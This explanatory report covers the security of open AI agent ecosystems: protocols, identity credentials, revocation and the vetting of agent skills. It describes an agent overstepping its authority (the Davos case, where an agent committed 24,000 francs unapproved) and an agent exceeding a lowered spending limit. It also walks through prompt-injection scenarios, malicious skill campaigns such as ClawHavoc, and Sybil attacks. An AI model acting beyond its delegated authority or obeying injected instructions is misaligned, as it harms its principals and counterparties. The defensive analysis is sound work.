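# Preventing harm from malicious actors in open AI agent ecosystems: the defences and their limits

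## How open agent ecosystems work and who attacks them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by operating other software, for example to search the web, send messages, edit files, run code or make payments. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that the term has no settled definition, but uses a similar working one. An open agent ecosystem is a setting in which anyone can run an agent or publish components for agents, and no single body governs all participants. Agents in it act for people and organisations, install software that strangers wrote, and deal with other agents that nobody has vouched for. Some of the people involved will be malicious. Preventing them from doing harm requires ordinary computer security and also some newer defences, because a sentence in the text an agent reads can redirect it without anyone hacking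 it in the usual sense.

Consumers are already taking part in these ecosystems. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI in some form for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend. Two months earlier, six major banks had warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*).

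A café owner might tell a purchasing agent to find a supplier for 20,000 paper cups, spend no more than $3,000 and get the cups delivered by the end of the month. The agent searches a registry, which is a public directory of agents, skills and tools, and installs a skill for comparing suppliers' quotes. A skill is a downloadable bundle of instructions, sometimes with code. The agent then contacts several sellers' agents, chooses one that the owner has never dealt with, agrees a price and pays. The owner is the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts, and the seller's agent is its counterparty. The agent's freedom to decide everything the owner didn't specify, including which skill to trust and whom to pay, is its delegated discretion.

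### The parts of an agent and the protocols between agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action and returns the result to the model as text, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes the task. The harness can also stop and ask a person for approval. The scaffold gives the model resources to act with, such as web access, files, a payment service and a memory that lasts from one task to the next.

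An agent also has permissions, meaning the accounts, files and money it can reach. The café owner's agent has a mailbox, a company card and a folder of past invoices. The model by itself can only write "pay this seller". The surrounding software holds the card and makes the payment, which is why many defences are built into that software and don't change the model.

Shared protocols let the agent reach tools and sellers that its developer has never heard of. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Somebody runs an MCP server that offers tools, and the agent's software discovers and calls them. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and hand over tasks without a person having to introduce them (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A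 joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a way to authorise payments. The café owner's agent might search the registry over MCP, negotiate over A2A and pay through AP2. The first stable version of A2A, from March 2026, introduced signed cards, which let a reader check who issued a card but not whether the issuer is honest.

These protocols have spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits and over 950 servers in the company's own directory. Public registries hold tens of thousands, according to *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so an agent that searches freely will mostly find tools from outside any one company's directory.

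*RuntimeTickets* (2026), a paper on securing agent skills, describes a skill as a package of instructions, helper scripts and reference files that an agent loads for a task. The model then reads the skill's text along with the agent owner's request, and the skill can act with the owner's authority.

### What makes an ecosystem open

Chen and colleagues define an open agentic system by five properties. A language model plans the actions at run time. External tools or skills have real side effects, such as writing files or calling online services. Memory persists between sessions. The system runs with privileges on the user's machine, in the cloud or both. Third parties can extend the system by adding tools inside the zone it trusts. The café owner's agent has all five properties, as do coding assistants such as Claude Code and the paper's main example, OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source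 agent framework that appeared in January 2026 and that anyone can install.

This definition describes one agent and its add-ons. A bank could run a system with all five properties entirely in-house, and it would not be an open ecosystem in the sense that matters to the café owner, who has to deal with strangers. Reid and colleagues fill this gap by sorting deployments into three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

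Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. If the café belonged to a chain and its agent ordered cups from the chain's warehouse agent, the two agents could trust each other because the chain ran both. Under federated governance, several organisations accept the rules of a marketplace or an agreement, and the café's agent would buy from a seller that the marketplace had admitted and could discipline. Open environments have no central body, so agents distrust each other by default and any trust has to come from verification. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) lists what the parties can no longer assume they share: an identity provider, an authorisation policy, an audit mechanism, a reputation system, incentive rules, or a means of settling payments.

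Whether an organisation is in the open tier depends on what it connects, however simple its technology, and it can enter by accident. Reid and colleagues warn that as soon as a customer sends an agent to a service built for human customers, the service has an outside agent that its operator does not control. Retailers are now deciding how much access to give these agents. According to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* (2026), Amazon blocked Meta's Muse shopping agent in September 2026, Walmart and Sephora admit selected agents, and Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy.

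Reid and colleagues see two options for an organisation that does operate in the open. It can narrow its agent's task and tools so that the agent can do little damage, or it can keep a general-purpose agent and have it seek out parties that have voluntarily adopted shared standards for identity and reputation. The second option depends on infrastructure that Reid and colleagues describe as largely immature.

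### Why discretion matters

Conventional security relies on knowing roughly what a program will do before it is released. An agent forms its plan while it runs, using the user's request, retrieved documents, tool output and memory. Chen and colleagues conclude that no bounded set of tests can therefore rule out unsafe behaviour on new inputs. Strangers write much of the material an agent uses. The seller's product page, the skill's advice on weighing quotes and the registry's listing all affect a payment made in the café owner's name.

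In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer asks an agent to summarise recent reports about a software project. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent, which has all of the developer's access, leaks the developer's cloud credentials. The logs show only tool calls that look legitimate.

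The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent that by sending the command and the data separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark the data as data, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The NCSC prefers the term "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, the post concludes that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection, so designers must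 manage it, perhaps by limiting what they use such systems for. If that is right, designers with better filters would still need to consider what an agent could do when an injection gets through.

Agents given discretion can also choose badly when no one is attacking them. NDTV Profit reports that in a Visa study of 22 models from 12 laboratories, shopping agents failed in about 43% of test runs, and in more than half of those failures they bought something that did not match the customer's stated requirements. Sellers could probably steer such agents without much difficulty, though this is inferred from error rates, not from measured attacks.

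An order form with fixed fields for quantity and price would take away the agent's discretion and leave a hostile seller few ways to manipulate it, but the agent could no longer ask whether the lids are included. More generally, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) argues that agents need free-form communication to handle tasks for which nobody wrote a procedure, and that the same freedom enables new threats, including secret collusion between agents.

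### Four sources of harm

Published classifications of these threats overlap but differ. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) divides the defender's work into protecting agents from compromise, protecting what users entrust to agents, and protecting everyone else from agents built to do harm. The adversaries in *SoK* (2026), a review of the attack surface of agents, include hostile users, people who control content that the agent reads, and suppliers of malicious plug-ins. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, also includes threats from flaws in the agent itself. Combining these classifications gives four sources of harm, each of which could arise in the cup purchase.

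The user may be the criminal, for example someone who wants to buy goods with a stolen card or flood sellers with false orders. The agent then works as designed, and the sellers bear the loss. Chen and colleagues cite a case from September 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group reportedly used Claude Code, with tools connected over MCP, to spy on roughly thirty targets, and the agent carried out most of the steps by itself. A company that provides an agent can close such a customer's account, but nobody can do the same for a self-hosted agent, which runs on its owner's machine outside any provider's control.

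Attackers can also publish malicious components. The quote-comparison skill might rank one seller first regardless of price, or send the owner's invoices to its author. *RuntimeTickets* assumes an attacker who can write any byte of the skill, and so can steer both the agent and any model used to inspect it. *InterSAGE* (2026) cites a real campaign, ClawHavoc, with more than 800 malicious skills. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical similar to the café's, in which an agent uses a product-comparison tool from a public directory, the tool skews its comparisons, and no review board exists to remove it. They add that other agents increasingly supply the tools in these directories. Research at the UK AI Security Institute found that the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

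A hostile seller can lie to a buyer's agent or use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a product page or in its own agent's messages. A lying seller might take the money and ship nothing, or copy a real firm's website. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that when Podqi, a company that monitors infringement, asked popular AI tools where to buy particular brands, more than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid site. A lie gives the buyer's agent a false belief about the goods or the seller, and a check on the seller may expose it. An injection changes what the agent believes it has been told to do, and even a genuine, registered company can send one. To make either method more likely to work, a seller can first use a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many satisfied customers.

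Finally, an agent may do harm that nobody requested. Știrile ProTV's *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru* (2026), a Romanian news item, retells a *New York Times* story about an American entrepreneur who asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the entrepreneur slept, the agent negotiated and accepted a commitment to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, without the authority to do so. Reid and colleagues describe a more ordinary hypothetical case, in which a company halves its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Neither case involves an attacker, but an attacker could exploit the same gap between what an agent is authorised to do and what it is able to do. An owner who has only the logs may also be unable to tell whether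 the agent made a mistake or an outsider steered it.

An attack can spread beyond the point where it entered. Chen and colleagues identify seven boundaries at which trust can fail: between user and agent, content and agent, planning and execution, agent and tool, running software and host machine, memory and future sessions, and supply chain and organisation. A malicious skill crosses the supply-chain boundary when the café's agent installs it and the content boundary when the model reads it. If its script opens the invoice folder, it has reached the host machine. If it leaves a note in memory naming a "preferred supplier", it will also influence next month's order. None of the seven boundaries separates one principal's agent from another's, so a seller's message has to count as content. The scheme therefore suits a single agent with add-ons better than a market.

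### Where prevention acts

A defence is preventive if it acts before the harm occurs. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which interrupt the path from a risky condition to a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. The classification depends on what counts as the failure. They class a cooling-off period before a transaction clears as recovery, because the agent has already made the bad deal, but for a café owner who cancels before the money leaves, it is prevention. Revocation, which means withdrawing a credential, a permission or a published component, can also be both. Removing a malicious skill from the registry protects people who have yet to install it, but comes too late for those it has already been used to rob.

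Acting early matters more in open settings. After a deal with another organisation, the counterparty ships goods or commits its own subcontractors, and the principal can seldom undo that alone. Agents also act faster than people can intervene, and Reid and colleagues note that deterrents such as dismissal do not work on identities that come and go. Chen and colleagues argue instead that designers cannot rule out compromise and must plan for recovery from the start. In practice, the two positions lead to many of the same measures. For example, a hard limit of $3,000 on the café's card prevents a larger theft and also caps the damage from an attack that gets past the other defences.

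In the cup purchase, the main defences act at these points:

| Point in the purchase | Defence | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone lists a skill or puts an agent into service | Legal duties | Registries and operators that would otherwise skip precautions |
| The owner gives the agent its task | The agent's own judgment | A user who orders a fraud |
| The agent finds the skill and is about to install it | Vetting | A malicious component |
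| The two agents make contact | Identity, through credentials (signed statements of who answers for an agent) | A party that nobody could trace afterwards |
| The agent chooses among sellers | Reputation | A seller with a record of cheating |
| The agent reads the seller's messages | The agent's own judgment | Deception and some prompt injections |
| The agent reaches for the invoices or the card | Limits on authority, above all least privilege (only the access that the current task needs) | Theft and overspending, whoever caused them |
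| The agent passes text or files to other agents | Containment | Spread from one victim to many |

Any of these defences can fail by being too strict or too lax. *RuntimeTickets* requires a defence against malicious skills to prevent the skill's harmful effect while still letting a harmless version of the same skill do its job. A defence deserves credit only if it meets both conditions, because it could meet the first by blocking every skill and the second by admitting every skill.

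### What researchers have studied

Research has concentrated on a few of these points. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, of which 45 dated from 2024 or later, 37 were preprints and 10 had appeared in peer-reviewed venues. They counted 11 papers on attacks, 10 benchmarks (standard tests) and 12 defences, but only three audits and two papers on operations. Seventeen papers dealt with the boundary between an agent and the content it reads, where prompt injection takes place. Only two dealt with registries and the supply chain, and both came from neighbouring engineering fields rather than from work on agents.

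The paper then compares the 12 defences with ten properties that a production platform ought to have. Counting partial coverage, 11 of the 12 control the agent's use of tools, two contain damage at run time and one checks where components come from. None protects the integrity of memory, although published attacks already poison it. The café owner could choose among several research designs for checking the payment before it goes out, but none of the 12 would establish whether the note about a preferred supplier can be trusted.

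Deployment controls such as signing, staged release, registry rules and revocation appear in seven of the 50 papers, and only one paper reports experience from a real deployment. None of the 10 benchmarks tests how quickly a revoked permission stops working, how long recovery takes, or whether an agent exceeds the permissions its tools declared. Chen and colleagues proposed eight measures, six of which no benchmark covered.

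Some of this imbalance comes from the method. Chen and colleagues chose the eight measures to capture what an attack's success rate leaves out, and existing benchmarks were built to record that rate, so low scores were to be expected. One analyst coded all the papers, and a second might have changed some of the counts. The search also ended in March 2026, before later work such as *RuntimeTickets*, which addresses malicious skills directly. The method is less able to explain the zeros for memory and revocation, and Chen and colleagues trace several of the gaps to missing foundations. Nobody can measure whether a skill has exceeded its declared permissions until there is a standard way to declare them, and a benchmark that runs for one session cannot detect a poisoned memory that takes effect in the next.

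## Tying agents to accountable people and organisations

If the café owner pays for 20,000 cups and none arrive, the owner needs somebody to complain to and perhaps sue. This cannot be the seller's agent, because it is not a legal entity, it owns nothing, and whoever runs it can delete it. The owner needs to know which person or company is responsible for the agent, preferably before paying.

### Identity binding and agent IDs

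In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term identity binding for authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to an agent, or to something the agent has done. Authentication could involve, for instance, checking that a packaging company exists and that the applicant represents it. Vehicle registration works similarly. A registry records who owns each car, and the licence plate links the car to its entry.

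Banks already authenticate their customers under know-your-customer rules. Many websites authenticate users less strictly at login and may learn only a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues find no comparable system for two agents that deal with each other directly, as in the cup purchase.

Linking an agent to a person or organisation is difficult because one model serves many customers at once, so knowing which model the seller's agent runs on does not help the café owner find the seller. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) therefore proposed identifiers for instances, such as a single chat session, much as an airline can identify a particular Boeing 747. In Chan and colleagues' definition, an instance has its own user, interaction history, tools and memory. Its agent ID contains at least a unique identifier, and can also include the identity of the person or organisation bound to the agent, documentation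 of the system and certificates from auditors. If the agent hands parts of a job to sub-agents, the ID can link their activity to the original agent. Investigators could also use an ID to connect complaints about one agent from several marketplaces. An IP address is a poor substitute because addresses change and many users share them.

### Four questions a credential may answer

A "verified agent" could mean several quite different things. The seller's service might want to know any of the following about the café's agent:

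| Question | Answer in the cup purchase | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | One instance of a particular shopping agent | An agent ID |
| Who operates it? | The AI company that hosts it | A certificate naming the operator |
| For whom does it act? | The café owner | An identity check on the owner, linked to the agent |
| What may it do? | Buy paper cups for up to $3,000 this month | A delegation that the owner has signed |

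Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others. A seller may be certain that a request came from a well-known AI company's servers without knowing which of the company's customers sent it. With a self-hosted agent, the operator and the principal are usually the same person, but there is no hosting company to ask who that person is.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate users in ways that outside services cannot detect, for example by operating a browser as if they were the user. The paper recommends an access token that names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that received it.

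### One request from start to finish

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, work out such a scheme in detail. They build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read a user's flight bookings, and on OpenID Connect, an extension that lets a website learn who a user is from a company where the user already has an account. Their scheme relies on digital signatures. A signer computes a signature with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it but cannot forge another. In the cup purchase, the process would run as follows:

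1. The café owner signs in to an identity provider, such as Google. The provider issues a user ID token, a signed record of who the owner is.
2. The owner registers the agent with the provider and obtains an agent-ID token, which holds the agent's identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits. A company that hosts agents could do this in the background.
3. The owner signs a delegation token. It contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, meaning a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. It also sets out the task and its limits, an expiry time, and perhaps an address where a service can check for revocation.
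4. The agent contacts the seller's service and presents the tokens, possibly packed into a single credential.
5. The service checks the signatures, confirms that the fingerprints match, and makes sure that the delegation is still valid and covers the order. If everything passes, it accepts the order and keeps a record.

Changing $3,000 to $30,000 in the delegation token would invalidate the owner's signature. To get a valid token for the larger amount, someone would need the owner's private key or would have to get the owner to approve it by mistake.

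Payment protocols apply the same idea to a single transaction. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), AP2 expresses the user's authorisation as a signed mandate that includes a hash of the transaction's contents, so a mandate for one order of cups cannot authorise a different order. The mandate could still authorise the same order twice, and the paper cites later work that limits each mandate to one use.

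So far the checks mostly protect the seller. The café owner needs protection too, and South and colleagues argue that both agents should authenticate each other. In their example, a hospital's agent files a claim with an insurer's agent. Without mutual checks, an impostor could pose as the hospital and submit false claims. Counterparties would also benefit from checking what an agent is authorised to commit to. If the other side in the Davos negotiation had asked for a signed delegation, it would have found that the entrepreneur's agent had no authority to make the deal.

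South and colleagues propose a design but do not test it. Using it would take considerable effort, because users may have to sign in separately to authorise an agent at each service, and each service has to support the new tokens.

### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, requires much less. It lets a website recognise an agent it has never dealt with, without an account or prior agreement. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in an online directory. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the directory's address. The website gets the public key from the directory and uses it to check the signature. It can store the key for later visits.

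Websites have so far relied mostly on weaker signs of a bot's identity. A bot can announce its name in a text field called the user agent, but any other bot can copy that name. An operator can publish the IP addresses its agents use, but it may be hard to establish who owns an address on a cloud platform.

A valid signature under Web Bot Auth shows that the sender holds a key published at a certain address. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can abandon one address and set up another. The protocol does not try to prevent this, because it is meant to help sites recognise honest operators when they return. For example, a shop that had no trouble with an address last month can reasonably treat its requests less strictly this month.

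The operator of a hosted agent normally owns the signing key, so if a café owner and a fraudster use the same shopping agent, their requests carry the same kind of signature. A seller that has only this signature must admit both or block both. To tell them apart, the seller needs an instance ID or a delegation token. Meunier and Major warn against giving each user a key instead, because websites could use the keys to track people.

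### Decentralised identifiers and proof of personhood

The schemes above depend on an identity provider or a web address, but a decentralised identifier (DID) can work without either. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a DID as an identifier that leads to a document with a public key, a verification method and an address for contacting the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that software can generate the identifier cryptographically, which makes it unique without a central provider. The café's agent could create one instantly and use it with every seller.

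The difficulty comes when someone steals the key. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compares several designs. In did:key, a common type, the identifier is derived from the key, so the owner cannot change the key without losing the identity. The did:web type lets the owner change the key but depends on ordinary internet domain names, which somebody else administers. NostrAgent has the owner publish a hash of the next key before using it, so that a thief with the current key cannot simply choose the next one. The owner can also withdraw a whole chain of delegations with one signed message.

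Larsen and Moghaddam's prototype passed empirical tests for 17 of 19 ways it might fail. But it has no single shared log, and it cannot detect an identity that publishes conflicting statements in different places. They accept this in exchange for simpler infrastructure.

A DID proves control of a key, but not that the controller is a registered company, or even a different person from the controller of another DID. One person can create thousands of DIDs. Some services would need proof only that their users are different people. A forum, for example, may not need to know who its members are, as long as each has only one account.

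Proof of personhood is meant to show that a distinct human is behind each account. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to screen out bots, are a weak form of it, and Chan and colleagues regard them as unreliable. In stronger systems, an issuer checks each applicant and gives each person one credential. Privacy-preserving versions let holders prove they have a valid credential without revealing which one, and use a different pseudonym at each site. A site can then enforce a limit of one account per person, but neither the site nor the issuer can track that person across sites.

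South and colleagues suggest combining this with delegation, so that a site reserved for humans could also admit agents that represent verified humans. Platforms have good reason to be interested. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. But a purely anonymous proof is of limited value to the café owner, because it shows only that some human is behind the seller's agent, and after a fraud the owner needs to know who that person is.

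### Standards and adoption in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is still a work in progress. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, took over the individual draft by Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, and published its own first version in September 2026. That version expires in March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper is about how organisations should identify and control agents that can access enterprise systems. That is an easier problem than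 the café's, because an enterprise can decide whose credentials to accept. According to the announcement of a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper has received more than 600 formal responses, and the project to demonstrate the technology is still only a plan.

Payment companies have gone further. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for certain cardholders of two banks. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. Card networks have an advantage because the cardholder's bank has already established who the cardholder is. The card networks are extending an existing federation to agents, which changes little in the open part of the ecosystem.

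The best available data on how many agents identify themselves comes from a count of products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that seven published stable names and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six used names resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from residential or local addresses. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

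These figures don't give the share of traffic, because one popular agent may send more requests than the other 29 together. More agents may also have started signing since then. More fundamentally, traffic is hard to count because bot detectors can measure only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026). Agents that pass for humans are therefore missing from both the total and the number identified.

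Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tried to recognise agents without their cooperation. They had seven browsing agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website, running each agent 1,000 times, and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movements told the agents from the humans and from one another almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). Browser characteristics alone gave 0.82. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one of the seven agents.

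The result is impressive, but the classifier was trained and tested on runs by the same seven products, none of which had been told to hide. Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. Detection of this kind could help a website notice an agent that has not signed its requests, but the website would still not know whose agent it was.

### "Know your agent" checks

Several companies now sell "know your agent" services, named after banks' know-your-customer checks. The web security company Akamai says that such checks prove who is behind an agent and why it is acting, whereas Web Bot Auth proves only where a request comes from. It is plausible that they prove who is behind an agent if someone trustworthy has checked the identity in the credential, but much harder to accept that they prove why it is acting. The signature on a credential shows that nobody altered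 its statement of purpose, but a fraudster can sign a false statement.

The fraud-prevention company SEON has a product that performs these checks. According to The Paypers, it verifies Web Bot Auth signatures, where agents provide them, to confirm which provider operates the agent. For unsigned requests, it makes an informed guess based on signals from the browser, device and session. It then scores the risk, and a bank might let an agent read a balance but ask the customer to verify their identity before a large withdrawal.

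LexisNexis Risk Solutions says that agent traffic in its network rose by more than 750% in the first half of 2026. BioCatch says that nearly half of the agent activity it detected in its customers' sessions took place during account opening. Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls* reports both figures, which come from companies that sell detection and count only what their products caught. Neither Biometric Update nor The Paypers gives an error rate for any of these services. A buyer would especially want to know what share of criminals' agents pass and what share of customers' agents the service turns away.

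### What a valid credential leaves open

Even if the seller's agent presents a genuine credential from a genuine company and the café's agent verifies it correctly, the company may still intend to send cheap cups that leak, or no cups. The credential lets the owner know whom to pursue, and the prospect of pursuit may deter the seller, but only if the owner can afford to act and the seller is within reach of a court. It is far from certain that both conditions hold for a $3,000 order from a company overseas.

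An honest principal's agent can also become harmful without any change in its credentials. If an attacker takes control of the café's agent through prompt injection, the agent still signs its requests with the right key on behalf of the right owner, so a service that checks only identity will accept them. The delegation's limits may reduce the damage, which is one reason to keep its permissions narrow.

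Stolen identities can pass identity checks, and so can rented ones, where a real person registers an agent for a fee and lets someone else direct it. Chan and colleagues warn that agent IDs could be stolen but don't estimate how often this happens. Identity checks still raise a criminal's costs. If a replacement identity costs $200 and a fraudulent seller can usually collect $3,000 before anyone blocks it, the fraud remains profitable. It stops being profitable if identities become expensive enough or victims report it quickly enough, neither of which depends on better cryptography.

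### The missing issuer

Every check in the cup purchase ultimately depends on trusting whoever vouched for the parties. Nobody can make everyone in an open environment obtain an identity, so, as Reid and colleagues point out, any identity system covers only those who choose to join. Du and colleagues leave open whether central platforms should allocate agent IDs at all.

South and colleagues suggest that AI companies could act as identity providers for their customers, or work with a provider. But these companies cannot vouch for a self-hosted agent, whose only connection with them may be a downloaded model. South and colleagues say that an organisation hosting its own agents can use its internal identity system. That is enough inside the organisation, but outsiders have no particular reason to trust it. The owner of a self-hosted agent can generate keys and sign requests as well as anyone,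 but has no independent party whose word the café would accept.

Governments and banks know who many people are, so they might fill part of the gap. But a government's digital identity may be of little use to a service abroad, and a card network's checks do not help when two agents exchange data but no money. Agents will probably hold several credentials, and each counterparty will decide which to accept. Reid and colleagues note that nobody is clearly responsible for making different vendors' identity systems work together.

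Even a willing issuer may be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which awarded privacy seals to websites, often without doing any of the checks it claimed to do. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, apparently because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from having one. An issuer that earns a fee for each agent it approves would be similarly tempted to approve agents without checking them.

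### Accountability and anonymity

Requiring every agent to carry its owner's name would make fraud easier to investigate. It would also increase the danger to whistleblowers who use agents to contact journalists and to anyone whose opinions could attract harassment. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these dangers and conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. They also warn that leaked records of which agents do what could help attackers pick valuable targets.

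Their main reply is that an identity can be bound to an agent without being published. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and disclose it only to authorised parties, as an internet provider may do in a criminal investigation. The café would know that the seller can be found if the cups do not arrive, and would learn the name only if it needed to. This works well against casual snooping but less well against a government that wants to find its critics, because the intermediary may have to hand over its list of names. Most of the protection depends on who has access and under what conditions, which Chan and colleagues leave open.

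Another reply is to collect and reveal less. South and colleagues acknowledge that the identity provider in their OpenID scheme could track which services an agent uses. They discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative. A person or organisation signs a set of claims, and the agent shows each service only the claims that service needs, without the provider taking part in each exchange. The café's agent could show that its owner is a registered business without revealing the home address. South and colleagues caution that these credentials need more work before they can match OpenID's established methods for renewing and revoking access.

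The case for requiring a name is stronger for some agents than for others, depending on what they do. *IDs for AI Systems* considers IDs most warranted where an agent could have a large effect, for instance by making payments or contacting real people. An agent that only reads public web pages seldom needs one. In a purchase, it seems fair to require more identification from a seller who takes payment in advance than from the buyer. Shops already work this way, since a business has to give its name but a customer paying cash does not.

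### Revoking a credential

A thief who copies a credential can use it until it stops working. The simplest design gives each credential a fixed life and does nothing else. The issuer then has a choice about the length of that life:

| Life of the credential | Longest time a thief can use it | Renewals per agent per day | Renewals per day for a million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 | 1 million |
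| 1 hour | 1 hour | 24 | 24 million |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 144 | 144 million |

Halving a credential's lifetime halves the time a thief can use it but doubles the number of renewals. With ten-minute credentials, an issuer serving a million agents handles about 1,700 renewals every second. The issuer also has to stay online. If it fails for an hour, every agent with a ten-minute credential is locked out within ten minutes, while only about one in 24 agents with 24-hour credentials is affected, if renewals are spread evenly over the day. The figures in the table apply only if the thief has taken just the credential. A thief who has also taken whatever the agent uses to renew it can keep renewing it, however short its lifetime, until somebody tells the issuer to stop.

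Alternatively, each service can check with the issuer that a credential is still valid every time an agent presents it. Revocation then takes effect immediately, but the issuer must be reachable for every transaction and may learn where each agent does business, which brings back the tracking problem. Services can reduce both problems by storing the issuer's answers for a while, but a revoked credential then keeps working until the stored answer expires.

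Under Web Bot Auth, an operator can remove a stolen key from its directory, but each website continues to accept the key until its stored copy of the directory expires. In the example in Meunier and Major's draft, that copy lasts 24 hours. The draft defines no revocation mechanism and gives operators no way to warn websites sooner. It recommends that a signature last no more than 24 hours, which limits the use of a copied signature, but someone who has stolen the key can make new ones.

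A service could reasonably accept a day-old credential from an agent reading a catalogue but insist on a fresh check before a payment. The design in *Provable Authority* includes such a check each time someone relies on an agent's authority. Fresh checks would also help when nothing has been stolen. In Reid and colleagues' example, a company's agent closed a deal above its newly lowered limit, and a check at closing would have shown the seller the new limit.

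## Checking skills, tools and agents before admission

A credential might show the café owner who published the quote-comparison skill, but not whether it copies the owner's invoices to a stranger. Somebody has to examine the skill to find that out, preferably before a registry lists it. At the start of 2026, one of the most popular skill registries did almost no vetting.

OpenClaw users find skills on a registry called ClawHub. In early February the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills listed there and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers and helpers for email and calendars. Their documentation included a step to first install another program, which stole passwords and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February the registry had grown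 to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had reached 824. Some of the new malicious skills were disguised as security scanners.

The attackers had little need to hide. According to The Hacker News (2026), anyone with a week-old account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, could publish a skill. OpenSourceMalware, which investigated the same campaign, found no evidence that any security tool scanned the listings. Many of the malicious instructions were in plain text in the skill's first paragraph, so even a crude check would probably have caught them.

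### What ClawHub changed

ClawHub's first response was to let signed-in users report skills. The registry automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported. This protects later users after a problem is noticed, but not the first victims. It also lets four accounts, which could all belong to one person, hide an honest competitor's skill.

Later in February, ClawHub began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. According to OpenClaw's announcement, the registry computes a fingerprint of the skill's files and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. VirusTotal examines any files it hasn't already analysed, partly with a language model. ClawHub then approves the skill, attaches a warning or blocks downloads, and repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw cautioned that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe, because a harmful instruction in ordinary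 language may match no known virus.

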